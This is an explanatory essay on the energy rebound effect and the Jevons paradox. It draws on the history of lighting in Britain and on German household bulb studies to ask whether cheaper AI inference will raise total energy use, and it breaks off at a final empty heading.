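# Lighting's rebound effect and the energy use of cheaper AI inference

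## Rebound, backfire and the formula that links price to energy use

The rebound effect is the part of an expected energy saving that is lost because people use more of a service once it becomes cheaper. A household that fits efficient bulbs pays less for each hour of light, so it may light more rooms or leave the lamps on for longer. Sometimes the extra use outweighs the saving and energy use rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

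Lighting has one of the longest records of any service for studying the rebound effect, because British data on its price and use go back centuries. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply the same reasoning to language models, whose output has become much cheaper within a few years. Does the lighting record give reason to expect that cheaper AI output will raise total energy use?

### Light and computed text

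An energy service is what people want from energy, such as a lit room or a journey. Light output is measured in lumens, and a lumen-hour is one lumen delivered for one hour. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) uses a figure of about 13 lumens for a wax candle.

An 800-lumen LED lamp draws about 9 to 12 watts and replaces a 60-watt incandescent bulb, according to the University of Maryland Extension (2026). The LED therefore produces 67 to 89 lumens per watt, compared with 13 for the incandescent. These are typical wattages for lamps on sale, not laboratory measurements, but the gap is too wide for that to change the comparison. Five hours of this light, or 4,000 lumen-hours, takes 0.3 kilowatt-hours with the incandescent and about 0.05 with the LED. LEDs can still improve. Under standards the US government adopted in 2024, a bulb of this brightness could use no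 more than 6.5 watts, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency rules.

With a language model, the energy service is computed text. Sellers charge for it by the token, roughly a short word or part of one, which the model reads or writes. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test, measured in dollars per question, has fallen 13-fold a year. The price of a token and the electricity used to process it do not necessarily fall at that rate.

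### Elasticity and rebound

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people use for a one per cent change in price. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining that sets out the relevant economics clearly, write it as

$$\varepsilon(P) = -\frac{P}{Q}\cdot\frac{dQ}{dP}$$

where $P$ is the price and $Q$ the quantity that buyers want at that price. The minus sign turns the result into a positive number, because quantity normally rises when price falls. Demand is elastic if the figure exceeds 1 and inelastic if it is below 1. Income elasticity is the matching measure for income: the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in what people earn.

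Rebound is the share of the expected energy saving that is lost because use rises. If rebound is 20 per cent, 80 per cent of the expected saving remains. Direct rebound comes from greater use of the service that became more efficient, as when people leave lamps on longer. Indirect rebound comes from spending the saved money on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. Backfire, also called Jevons' paradox, is rebound above 100 per cent, which means that total energy use rises. *Expert Assessment*, a 2025 study of AI's environmental risks, treats "rebound effect" and "Jevons' Paradox" as two names for one thing, but energy use still falls when rebound is below 100 per cent. Published estimates for lighting range from 5 per cent to 200 per cent, depending on whose lighting is studied.

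### Jevons, Khazzoom and Brookes

Jevons wrote when engineers were making steam engines that did more work for each tonne of coal. He argued that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that economical use of fuel meant less consumption of it, and that the "very contrary is the truth". In his account, better engines made steam power cheaper, which let industry expand and burn more coal.

Part of that expansion came from displacing other sources of power. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons described steam engines replacing water-wheels in one mill after another as the engines improved. He noted that engineers had already brought the water-wheel close to its mathematical limit, while the engine gave only a fraction of the power it could. By 1856 steam supplied nearly six times as much power as water in British textile factories. Coal use could therefore rise steeply even in a trade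 whose demand for power grew slowly, because coal was replacing water power.

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's case about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

In the 1980s, the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the idea that gains in energy efficiency might increase energy consumption, a problem for governments that relied on efficiency to cut it. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, named the claim and expressed it in the mathematics of standard growth theory. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, the effect depended largely on how easily firms could substitute energy for labour, capital and materials. If substitution is easy, firms respond to cheaper energy services by using energy for work that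 workers and other kinds of machines used to do, and total energy use can rise.

Saunders found that the theory allows this outcome under fairly reasonable conditions, but said the analysis by no means proved the postulate. Saunders also found that efficiency gains can separately lead to the same result by speeding up economic growth, because a larger economy uses more energy. However, Fouquet and Pearson report that empirical studies have tended to find rebounds small enough for energy use to fall. They also cite a possible explanation from Robert Ayres and colleagues (2005), who proposed that radical inventions like the steam engine produce large rebounds, while improvements to existing devices produce small ones.

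### The formula

Any forecast of energy use assumes some price elasticity, as two caricatures from Fouquet and Pearson show. Suppose a lamp needs 10 per cent less energy for the same light. An "efficiency optimist" expects energy use to fall by 10 per cent. This assumes that people will use exactly as much light as before, which means a price elasticity of zero. A "lazy economist" sees that the price of electricity has not changed and expects electricity use to stay the same. This assumes that people will use about 10 per cent more light, which means an elasticity of one. Neither has looked at how people respond to the price of light itself.

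To put any elasticity in place of zero or one, let the price of the service fall by a factor $f$, so that $f = 5$ means a fifth of the old price. Let the electricity that each unit of the service takes fall by a factor $g$. If the price elasticity is a constant $e$, the quantity that people use is proportional to $P^{-e}$, and dividing the price by $f$ multiplies the quantity by $f^e$. Each unit now takes $1/g$ of the old electricity. Total energy use for the service therefore changes by

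$$\frac{f^e}{g}$$

Energy use rises if this ratio exceeds 1. When price and electricity per unit fall in step, $f$ equals $g$ and the ratio becomes $f^{e-1}$, which exceeds 1 only if $e$ does. This is the familiar rule that efficiency backfires when demand is elastic. When they fall by different factors, the rule changes. Setting $f^e = g$ and taking logarithms gives the break-even elasticity, above which energy use rises:

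$$e^* = \frac{\ln g}{\ln f}$$

A switch from incandescent bulbs to LEDs is close to a case with $f = g = 5$ and an elasticity of 0.5. Use rises by a factor of $5^{0.5}$, or 2.24, so energy use falls to 2.24/5, or 45 per cent of its old level. If people had not changed their behaviour, it would have fallen to 20 per cent. The saving is therefore 55 percentage points instead of 80, and the missing 25 points are 31 per cent of the expected saving.

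A common shortcut sets direct rebound equal to the price elasticity, $e$, which would give 50 per cent here. The exact expression is $(f^e - 1)/(g - 1)$, which is close to $e$ only when $f$ and $g$ are equal and barely above 1, as with a one per cent improvement. For a fivefold improvement, the shortcut overstates rebound when demand is inelastic and understates it when demand is elastic. At an elasticity of 1.2, for example, rebound is 147 per cent, while the shortcut gives 120 per cent.

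If the price falls tenfold while electricity per unit falls only threefold, the break-even elasticity is $\ln 3 / \ln 10$, or about 0.48. Energy use rises at any elasticity above that, even if demand is inelastic.

| Price elasticity | Energy use when $f = g = 5$ (before = 100) | Energy use when $f = 10$, $g = 3$ (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 105 |
| 1 | 100 | 333 |
| 1.2 | 138 | 528 |

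The rows from 0.5 to 1.2 match the range of estimates that Hull and Sattath collect for rented cloud computing, the nearest market to inference they could find. With $f = g = 5$, the results in these rows range from a large energy saving to a clear backfire. With $f = 10$ and $g = 3$, energy use rises in all of them.

### What sets the two factors

The gap between $f$ and $g$ matters in practice for AI. *Photons = Tokens*, a 2026 paper on the physics and economics of AI, lists six causes of cheaper tokens. Four of them cut the energy per token, and two cut only the dollar cost. A price cut from either of those two has $g = 1$, so its break-even elasticity is zero and energy use rises if buyers use any more tokens at all. (Rebound has no meaning in that case, since there was no energy saving to lose.) The paper rests its forecast of rising energy use on a stronger claim, that each tenfold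 fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which amounts to an elasticity above 1. Its list of causes implies that a lower elasticity would be enough for energy use to rise.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) also predicts that demand for inference will be elastic, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. The prediction is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. The paper needs elastic demand for its result that total spending rises as price falls, but spending and energy use cross their thresholds together only if $f$ equals $g$.

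The price of a lumen-hour can also fall by less than the electricity it uses, because the price includes the bulb and an efficient bulb may cost more to buy. If the price falls by a factor of $f = 4$ and the electricity by a factor of $g = 5$, the break-even elasticity is 1.16.

A similar and much larger effect appears when tokens are only part of what the buyer pays for. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on the use of AI models to evaluate work, warns against treating the Jevons analogy as a law and points to integration and review costs, which can be far higher than the cost of inference. Suppose tokens make up 20 per cent of the cost of a finished piece of work and human review the rest. A tenfold fall in the token price cuts the total from 100 to 82, so $f$ for the buyer is 1.22 instead of 10. If the electricity per task falls threefold, the break-even elasticity of demand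 for finished work is about 5.5, which makes backfire through price alone look very unlikely. The same fall in token prices can thus lead to opposite forecasts, depending on the share of tokens in the buyer's costs.

### When elasticity changes along the way

The formula assumes that $e$ stays constant as the price falls, which is a strong assumption when the fall is fivefold or tenfold. Hull and Sattath use a straight-line demand curve, $Q = 1 + 3(1 - P)$, on which elasticity is 3 at the starting price of 1 and drops as the price does. If electricity per unit falls in step with price, energy use on this curve rises to a peak of a third above its starting level when the price reaches two thirds, then returns to its starting level when the price reaches one third. At a fifth of the original price, it is 32 per cent lower than at the start. Holding the elasticity at its initial value of 3 would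 instead predict a 25-fold rise.

The reason is saturation, the stage at which further price falls add little to use. On this curve, buyers never want more than four units, even at a price of zero. Real demand doesn't have to follow a straight line, but the example shows why an elasticity measured in one decade is weak evidence of the elasticity in another.

### Price, income and new uses

When a price falls, the same people with the same incomes buy more, which is a movement along the demand curve. Rebound includes only this increase. Higher incomes, population growth and new uses unrelated to price shift the whole curve, so that people would buy more even at the old price.

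Counting income and population growth as rebound can make a saving look like backfire. In the example with $f = g = 5$ and an elasticity of 0.5, energy use fell to 45 per cent of its old level. If incomes also double over the same years, with an income elasticity of 1, and population grows by a fifth, use of light rises a further 2.4-fold and energy use ends at 107 per cent of its old level. Comparing only the two energy totals would give a rebound of 109 per cent, an apparent Jevons paradox. The true rebound is still 31 per cent, and without the better lamps energy use would have reached 240 per cent of its old level.

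New uses are the hardest to classify. A firm that begins to translate its archive because translation has become cheap has moved along the demand curve, but if it begins because models can now handle a language they previously could not, the curve has shifted. *Expert Assessment* gives Meta as an industrial example of rebound because the company's electricity demand for AI kept growing despite efficiency gains, and those gains prompted "additional novel AI use cases". Efficiency presumably made some of those uses affordable, but others may have arisen because the models got better, and the rise in total demand does not distinguish between these causes.

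### Three meanings of total energy use

"Total energy use" sometimes means the energy used for a single service, such as the electricity for a household's lamps or for answering a given kind of request with a language model. Both the formula and direct rebound refer to this quantity.

It can also mean a whole sector, such as all the lighting in a country or all its data centres. The lighting total includes lamps that nobody has replaced, and the data-centre total includes training models, storing files and running websites as well as inference. Sector totals are easier to find than figures for one service, so they often appear in arguments about rebound, but they combine the response to price with every other shift in demand.

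The third meaning is energy use across the whole economy, including the effects of indirect rebound and faster growth. The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate is about energy use at this scale, and the UK Energy Research Centre assessed it that way as part of a review of more than 500 studies. Economy-wide effects are hard to detect from changes in lighting alone. The EU's ban on incandescent bulbs was expected to save 40 terawatt-hours a year, which Fouquet and Pearson put at about 1.1 per cent of the EU's electricity generation. Even if rebound had cancelled the whole saving, the effect would be hard to distinguish from yearly changes in total generation.

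What an estimate includes can change both the measured size of the rebound and the conclusion about whether it amounts to backfire. When steam engines took over the mills, Britain burned more coal and used less water power. Measuring only coal captures all of the extra burning, while measuring all the power the mills used shows a smaller rise, because some of the steam power only replaced water power.

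## Three centuries of cheaper light in Britain

To estimate the elasticity of demand for light, economists need the price of a lumen-hour in each period and the number of lumen-hours people used. Account books don't record either figure. Eton College and the Navy recorded what they paid for candles, and gas companies reported what they charged for gas, but a pound spent on candles bought far less light than a pound spent on gas.

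### From the price of fuel to the price of light

The American economist William Nordhaus found a way round this in the 1990s, while studying how official statistics measure inflation. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters to price illumination itself across lighting technologies from different eras. A price index that tracks the price of candles and then of electricity misses the improvement in lamps.

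Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, applied the method to Britain and added the quantity of light that people used, which Nordhaus's series lacked. The price of light is the price of the fuel divided by the light each unit yields. In 1800 a kilowatt-hour of lighting fuel, mostly tallow (animal fat), cost 25 pence in the prices of 2000 and yielded 36 lumen-hours, so a million lumen-hours cost just under £7,000. In 2000 a kilowatt-hour of electricity cost 4 pence and yielded 25,000 lumen-hours, so a million lumen-hours cost £1.60. Over those two centuries fuel became about six times cheaper and lamps became about 700 times more efficient.

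The records behind these figures vary in quality. Fouquet and Pearson took candle prices from the purchases of schools, colleges, Greenwich Hospital and the Navy. Their price series begin in 1823 for gas, 1857 for petroleum and 1898 for electricity. Quantities are harder to establish. National figures for gas consumption start only in 1881, so they scaled up London's consumption for earlier decades. They also had to estimate how much of each fuel went into lamps instead of stoves and motors. For gas, they put the share used in lamps at 91 per cent in 1900 and 5 per cent in 1950. Most of their estimates of these shares rely partly on qualitative evidence. They found too little data on lamp prices, so their price of light covers only the fuel.

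### Price and use since 1711

The table gives their figures, with money in the prices of 2000. The last column multiplies price by use and divides by income.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours used per person | Share of income spent on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1711 | £15,000 | £1,500 | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| 1750 | £14,500 | £2,000 | 1,300 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
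| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3,100,000 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13,000,000 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used as much light in a year as a wax candle gives in 85 hours, or about 14 minutes a night. In 1900 the average person's daily use equalled roughly one hour of light from a 60-watt incandescent bulb (about 700 lumens). In 2000 it equalled about 51 hours, spread over homes, shops, offices and streets. An hour of that bulb's light would have cost £5.60 in 1800, 18 pence in 1900 and less than a fifth of a penny in 2000.

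Gas brought the first large fall in price. Early gas lamps gave twice as much light per unit of energy as tallow candles, and gas took over most of the market between the 1810s and about 1850. Pipes cost too much for many households until the 1890s, when gas companies introduced coin-operated meters. From the 1860s, poorer homes turned to kerosene, which needed only a cheap portable lamp, though it never supplied more than a fifth of Britain's light. Electric light arrived in the 1880s but became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, partly because gas lamps improved so much in response to competition.

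Most of the fall in the price of light had happened by 2000. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which uses newer figures from Fouquet, puts the 2023 price at £2.15 per million lumen-hours, in 2000 pounds.

### A test with two elasticities of one

Before estimating any elasticities, Fouquet and Pearson tried a simple check. If the price and income elasticities both equal 1, use per person should rise by the factor by which the price fell, multiplied by the factor by which income rose.

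Between 1800 and 1900, the price of light in Britain fell 32-fold and income rose 1.8-fold. If use had grown in proportion to both changes, it would have risen just under 60-fold, but it rose about 230-fold. In the twentieth century, the price fell 100-fold and income rose 5.3-fold. The same calculation gives a rise of about 500-fold, but use rose only about 50-fold. Demand therefore responded much more strongly in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth.

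The check cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of income. A price elasticity of 1.4 with an income elasticity of 1 reproduces the nineteenth-century rise, and so does a price elasticity of 1.2 with an income elasticity of 2.1. Only the price elasticity matters for rebound, so another method is needed to separate the two.

### Elasticities by decade

Light use, income and the cheapness of light all rose for most of two centuries, and any series that rise for so long will look related whether or not one drives another. Economists guard against this by testing for cointegration, which means that the series drift together instead of merely drifting. For light the relationship takes the form

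$$\ln q_t = a + m \ln y_t - e \ln p_t + u_t$$

where $q$ is light use per person, $y$ is income per person and $p$ is the price of light in year $t$. The income elasticity is $m$ and the price elasticity is $e$. The term $u$ is the gap between actual use and the level that income and price would lead one to expect. If the series are cointegrated, the gap keeps closing. An error-correction model estimates the two elasticities together with the speed at which use returns towards the expected level.

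Fouquet and Pearson fitted such models to every fifty-year window from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008. The elasticity for any year is the average over all the windows that contain it. For 1950, for example, the average over fifty windows is 1.01 for income elasticity and 0.47 for price elasticity. These figures draw on data from 1900 to 2000, with the most weight on the years near 1950. The averaging smooths out errors, but it also spreads any sudden change in behaviour over several decades.

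| Decade | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1800s | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1840s | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1860s | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1890s | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1900s | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1930s | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1950s | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1980s | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2000s | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The price elasticity of demand for light stayed near 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below 1 after 1900 and has been between 0.4 and 0.8 since 1930. For small gains in efficiency, these estimates imply a rebound of 120 to 170 per cent, or backfire, until about 1900, and a rebound of 40 to 80 per cent since 1930. Other things being equal, better lamps have therefore saved energy for about a century, but often half or less of what an engineer would expect.

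Income elasticity peaked later and much higher. In the 1890s, light use rose by about a third with a 10 per cent rise in income. By the 2000s, it rose by about 3 per cent.

### How far to trust the peak

For windows centred roughly on 1850 to 1870, the models gave income elasticities between about −2 and −10, which would mean people cut their use of light sharply as they grew richer. The tests also could not rule out that the series were unrelated in those years. Fouquet and Pearson had no satisfactory explanation and discarded these estimates. They gave no average for 1853 to 1864, for which fewer than five estimates remained. The income figures for the 1850s and 1860s must therefore rest on a few years at the edges of the gap, close to the peak in price elasticity.

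As a further check, the next table shows the test applied to their data for each half-century, first with both elasticities set to one and then with the average of the published decade elasticities for that half-century.

| Period | Growth in use per person if both elasticities are 1 | Growth implied by the decade elasticities | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 2.6-fold | 3.4-fold | 12-fold |
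| 1850–1900 | 22-fold | about 250-fold | 20-fold |
| 1900–1950 | 23-fold | 15-fold | 12-fold |
| 1950–2000 | 23-fold | 7-fold | 4-fold |

The decade elasticities match twentieth-century growth in light use reasonably well. For 1850 to 1900, when they are highest, they imply more than ten times the actual growth, and for 1800 to 1850 they imply too little. Some mismatch is expected, because each decade's elasticity draws on up to a century of data, and error-correction models can include a time trend that this calculation omits. The estimate of light use in 1850 also depends on scaling up figures for London's gas. But demand may well have surged earlier than the elasticities indicate, in the decades when gas replaced tallow, and the height of their later peak looks doubtful.

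Fouquet and Pearson acknowledge that the elasticities may be artefacts of their methods. The economist Lutz Kilian questioned whether anyone can estimate long-run elasticities from one country's history rather than by comparing many countries. In their 2005 paper, Fouquet and Pearson judged the data good enough for orders of magnitude but not for econometrics. Their totals have also changed between publications. *Long Run Trends in Energy Services* put British light use in 2000 at 1,270 trillion lumen-hours, against 775 trillion in the 2012 paper, and its figure for 1800 was almost three times the 2012 paper's. The fall in elasticity between the two centuries is too large for such revisions to eliminate.

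### Energy used for light

The 2005 figures also show how energy use changed, because the energy used equals the light produced divided by the efficiency of the lamps.

| Year | Light used (trillion lumen-hours) | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour | Energy used for light (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.05 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | 11 | 500 | 22 |
| 1950 | 250 | 11,600 | 22 |
| 2000 | 1,270 | 25,000 | 51 |

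The energy Britain used for lighting rose about 16-fold in the nineteenth century. It hardly changed in the first half of the twentieth, although people's use of light rose more than 20-fold, because electric lamps were much more efficient than gas. It more than doubled between 1950 and 2000, as incomes tripled and the efficiency of lamps only doubled.

These totals include the effects of higher incomes and a population that almost quadrupled over the two centuries. They cover only the energy used at the lamp. A power station burns about three units of fuel for each unit of electricity that reaches a customer, so the twentieth-century increase in fuel use was larger.

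Over the two centuries together, the price of light fell by a factor of about 3,900 and the energy used per lumen-hour fell by a factor of about 700, so the break-even elasticity is 0.79. It is below 1 because part of the fall in price came from cheaper fuel. The nineteenth-century estimates are well above 0.79, and most of those since 1930 are well below it. The estimate for the 1900s is 0.9, which is between 0.79 and 1, so better lamps alone would have saved some energy, but better lamps and cheaper fuel together would have raised energy use.

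### Access, new uses and necessity

People responded much more strongly to cheaper light in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth, and Fouquet and Pearson point first to access to explain why. The upper and growing middle classes could get gas from the 1840s, and kerosene reached poorer homes from the 1860s, so falling prices met previously unsatisfied demand.

They also suggest that the uses of light change past a threshold. A candle or two gives a little relief from the dark and lets people finish their chores. With enough light, people can work, study and socialise at night, and cities become easier to live in. Light then complements many other activities, and people want more of it as they can afford more of those. On this account, light was a luxury in late Victorian Britain. It became a necessity by about 1950, as evening activities became ordinary, and demand began to level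 off. Light use was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

Households never spent more than a small part of their budgets on light, so cheaper light cannot have made them much richer. Most of the response to the lower price must have come from substitution, as light became cheaper relative to almost everything else a family could buy. Between 1800 and 1900 the price of light fell about 30-fold, while the price of passenger transport fell three-fold and that of heating by only 40 per cent.

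The explanation fits the broad trend in the estimates, but the statistics don't test it directly. The models include only income and the price of light. Fouquet and Pearson left out urbanisation and the spread of gas mains and power lines because these moved too closely with income to separate their effects. Some of the estimated response to price or income may therefore be the effect of new gas mains and new kinds of lamp.

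In Britain, backfire ended once income passed about £3,300 per person. Fouquet and Pearson do not treat this threshold as a rule for poorer countries today, because many people there already have incandescent bulbs and have seen much of the fall in the price of light that was still to come in Victorian Britain.

### A single elasticity for all countries

*The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) uses data that overlap heavily with the British record but reaches a different conclusion. Saunders had named the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate in 1992. The paper uses 17 observations of light use per person. Seven are for Britain between 1700 and 2000 and come from Fouquet and Pearson's earlier work. The others cover China, the United States, several groups of countries and the two billion people who had no mains electricity in 1999.

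One equation fits them all closely:

$$\varphi = \beta \cdot \frac{gdp}{CoL}$$

Here $\varphi$ is light use per person, $gdp$ is output per person and $CoL$ is the cost of light, which adds a third to the cost of energy to cover lamps and fittings. Multiplying both sides by the cost of light shows that, under this equation, people spend a constant share of GDP, $\beta$, on light, whatever its price. The best estimate of that share is 0.72 per cent, with a range of 0.39 to 1.30 per cent. A constant share requires price and income elasticities of exactly 1. When Tsao and colleagues let the elasticities vary, they got 0.90 for price and 1.08 for income, but thought the improvement in fit was too small to matter given the errors in the data. A version published in 2010 reached the same conclusion, and Tsao and other co-authors went on to forecast a tenfold rise in light use by 2030.

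The fit is close largely because light use per person varies 230,000-fold across the 17 observations, which makes a sixfold change easy to miss. On the paper's own British figures, the share of GDP spent on light was about 1.7 per cent in 1800, 0.5 per cent in 1850, 2.1 per cent in 1900, 1.0 per cent in 1950 and 0.3 per cent in 2000. An elasticity below 1 would produce a drop like the one after 1900. Unit elasticities predict that British use grew about 1,100-fold in the twentieth century, but in the paper's data it grew 174-fold. Tsao and colleagues considered the possibility that the share declines as countries grow richer, and could not rule it out.

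The way economists construct such data also biases the estimated elasticity toward 1. For Britain, they calculate light use by multiplying fuel use by the efficiency of lamps, and the price of light by dividing the fuel price by the same efficiency. If the efficiency estimate is twice the true value, the calculated quantity of light doubles and its price halves, which looks exactly like a unit-elastic response. Tsao and colleagues revised the estimate for Britain in 2000 from 25 lumens per watt to 54, because the older figure seemed to reflect too many incandescent bulbs. The new figure may be right, but the revision moves the observation along the fitted line, so it cannot count as evidence against that line. Fouquet and Pearson's estimates have the same problem.

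When the British observations are taken alone, both studies show inelastic demand for light in the twentieth century, but they differ on the nineteenth. Tsao and colleagues used an income series that grew 2.8-fold, against 1.8-fold in Fouquet and Pearson's paper, and their figure for light use in 1800 is two and a half times higher. In their data, use per person grew 98-fold over the century, not far above the 79-fold growth expected if the price and income elasticities were both 1. If the income elasticity was above 1.2, the price elasticity was below 1 and better lamps saved energy. In Fouquet and Pearson's data, the income elasticity would have to exceed 3.3 for better lamps to have saved energy. Victorian backfire is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it depends on rough figures for 1800.

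Fouquet and Pearson think it unlikely that elasticities stay at 1 through every phase of economic development, and the British figures since 1900 support this view. If elasticity were constant and near 1, each gain in efficiency would leave energy use roughly unchanged in any country and at any date. If it rises and falls instead, a forecaster has to know how far the use of a service has developed.

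Tsao and colleagues found no sign of saturation in the countries that used the most light. To examine where it might come from, they split light use per person into the brightness of the surroundings, the hours for which they are lit and the area lit for each person. In the United States in 2001 these were roughly 500 lumens per square metre, 5,840 waking hours a year and 46 square metres. The hours can hardly rise, since people need darkness to sleep. Brightness might rise, because an overcast day outdoors is ten times brighter than a typical office. The area might also rise as homes grow and cities light more of their streets and parks. Light use could therefore grow, but this is no evidence that people would want more light.

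### Heat, power and transport

If elasticity rises and falls for energy services in general, it should do so for services other than light. In their 2005 paper, Fouquet and Pearson ran the test with unit elasticities on light, power (the work done by machines and animals) and passenger transport. They left out heating because they had no usable figures for its quantity. The numbers are growth in use per person.

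| Service | 1750–2000: predicted | 1750–2000: actual | 1950–2000: predicted | 1950–2000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000-fold | 50-fold | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| Transport | 3,000-fold | 250-fold | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| Light | 160,000-fold | 40,000-fold | 24-fold | 5-fold |

For each row, a single elasticity, applied to both price and income, would make the prediction match the actual figure. For light, it is 0.88 over the whole period and 0.51 since 1950. The corresponding figures are 0.69 and 0.77 for transport, and 0.57 and 0.77 for power. Demand for light became less responsive to price and income in the late twentieth century, while demand for transport and power became more responsive.

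This comparison is crude because power and transport became only about 1.6 times cheaper after 1950 while incomes rose three- or fourfold, so the later figures mostly reflect income and are weak evidence about price. Fouquet (2026) does report, in *A historical perspective on energy innovation*, that rebound effects have tended to decrease with economic development. An earlier book by Fouquet also identified periods of possible backfire outside lighting, in passenger transport from the 1840s to the 1920s and in freight from 1715 to the 1930s. These periods began at different dates and ended later than the one for light, so national income alone does not determine when demand for a service levels off.

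The 2005 paper offers a possible reason for the difference. People came to own their means of transport and many of their machines, and a private car is worth more to its owner than the kilometres it covers. Cars may have started a second period of growth in the demand for travel, after the railways. If so, demand for a service that appears to be levelling off can grow again when a new technology changes what people get from it. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) warns against relying too much on past trends for long-run forecasts of energy use, since new technologies, rebound and saturation can all break those trends.

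## Household studies of more efficient bulbs

The British record covers homes, offices, factories and streets together, over decades in which incomes also rose. Household studies measure rebound more directly by comparing how much people use a lamp before and after they replace an inefficient bulb with an efficient one. They find much smaller effects. Lorna Greening, David Greene and Carmen Difiglio (2000) reviewed research on many uses of energy and put the direct rebound for household lighting at 5 to 12 per cent. The British price elasticities since 1930 imply 40 to 80 per cent for small gains in efficiency.

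Greening and co-authors based their range on only four studies, whose methods they doubted, and considered the results inconclusive. In *On the evidence of rebound effects in the lighting sector*, Blum, Hübner and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature again and estimated the short-term rebound effect in homes at between just above zero and about 10 per cent. By then they could also draw on a large survey from Germany.

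### Old and new bulbs in German homes

*A Brighter Future* (Schleich, Mills and Dütschke, 2014) uses a survey of 6,409 German households, conducted in May and June 2012, about the last bulb each had replaced. Respondents gave the type and wattage of the old and new bulbs, the room, and whether the new bulb was on for longer each day. The researchers kept only the roughly 3,900 replacements made since 2010, to limit recall errors. They converted watts into lumens using typical figures for each type of bulb. Respondents reported changes in burning time in bands, such as 15 to 30 minutes a day longer, which the researchers compared with standard figures for how long lamps in each room are on.

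Most people (72 per cent) had replaced a bulb with another of the same type, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Replacements that were no more efficient than the old bulb were on average 1.4 per cent brighter and burned 1.5 minutes a day longer, while more efficient replacements were 24 per cent brighter and burned 8 minutes longer. Schleich and colleagues attribute the difference, 23 percentage points in brightness and 6.5 minutes a day, to efficiency.

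They then calculated the rebound for each switch from the reported rise in light use (brightness multiplied by hours), so they didn't need a price elasticity. For switches from incandescent or halogen bulbs to compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs) or LEDs, the average rebound was 6.3 per cent. About 60 per cent of it came from brighter bulbs and the rest from longer hours. The new bulbs were about 4.4 times as efficient as the old ones, so a 6.3 per cent rebound means that households used about 21 per cent more light. The switch would have backfired only if they had used more than 4.4 times as much.

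The rebound was smaller for the main bulb in the living or dining room, the one that people replaced most often. The new bulb was about 10 per cent brighter and burned 9 minutes longer each day, on top of a typical three hours. This gave a rebound of 2.6 per cent, mostly from longer hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 4.4 per cent, but its abstract and results give 2.6.) Main bulbs burn longer than most others and so account for more of the energy, and respondents probably remember them better.

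Results varied widely around the averages. About half of the more efficient bulbs were brighter than the ones they replaced. About a third were dimmer, and in those cases the household saved more energy than an engineer would have predicted.

Some of the extra brightness may have been unrelated to the cost of light. CFLs take time to warm up and many people dislike the colour of their light, so some buyers may have chosen stronger ones to compensate. Others may have misread the packet. An 11-watt LED seems almost the same as a 9-watt one but gives about a fifth more light. If these reasons account for much of the rebound, a further fall in the cost of light would not produce more of it.

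### How much of the evidence concerns LEDs

The German rebound figures cover 441 CFLs and 162 LEDs. Average rebound was 7.1 per cent for CFLs and 4.3 per cent for LEDs, a difference that is not statistically significant. Rebound was about 9.5 per cent for the 71 LEDs that replaced incandescents and roughly zero for the 91 that replaced halogens, because the LEDs that replaced halogens were often dimmer than the old bulbs.

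Bright LEDs had barely reached the shops in 2012, which may be why switching to LEDs did not make living rooms brighter. Schleich and colleagues warned that better LEDs might bring a larger rebound. Mills and Schleich (2013), in *Household Transitions to Energy Efficient Lighting*, had already found larger increases in brightness among German households, 23 per cent when they switched from incandescents to CFLs and 47 per cent when they switched to LEDs. If the new bulbs are five times as efficient, 47 per cent more light is a rebound of about 12 per cent, before counting any change in hours of use.

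By 2019 buyers could find an LED to match almost any household bulb. Eberling, Dütschke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Licensing and Rebound Effects in the residential lighting area*, asked 491 Germans who did not yet have an LED in their most-used room to imagine that the bulb there had failed. They could choose an LED that was darker than the old bulb, about as bright, or brighter, and one participant in ten would receive the LED they chose. Of the participants, 25 per cent chose the brighter LED, 70 per cent the similar one and 5 per cent the darker one. The average rebound from the choice of bulb was 5.2 per cent, which excludes any change in hours of use because the experiment did not measure them.

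The experiment mainly tested moral licensing, the idea that people who feel they have behaved well allow themselves a small lapse afterwards. Some participants first reviewed a list of easy green habits, such as sorting waste, to make them feel virtuous. They were no more likely than the others to choose the brighter bulb. Of the 124 people who did choose it, 80 said they preferred brighter lighting, which suggests their rooms had been a little too dim.

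### Evidence from electricity use

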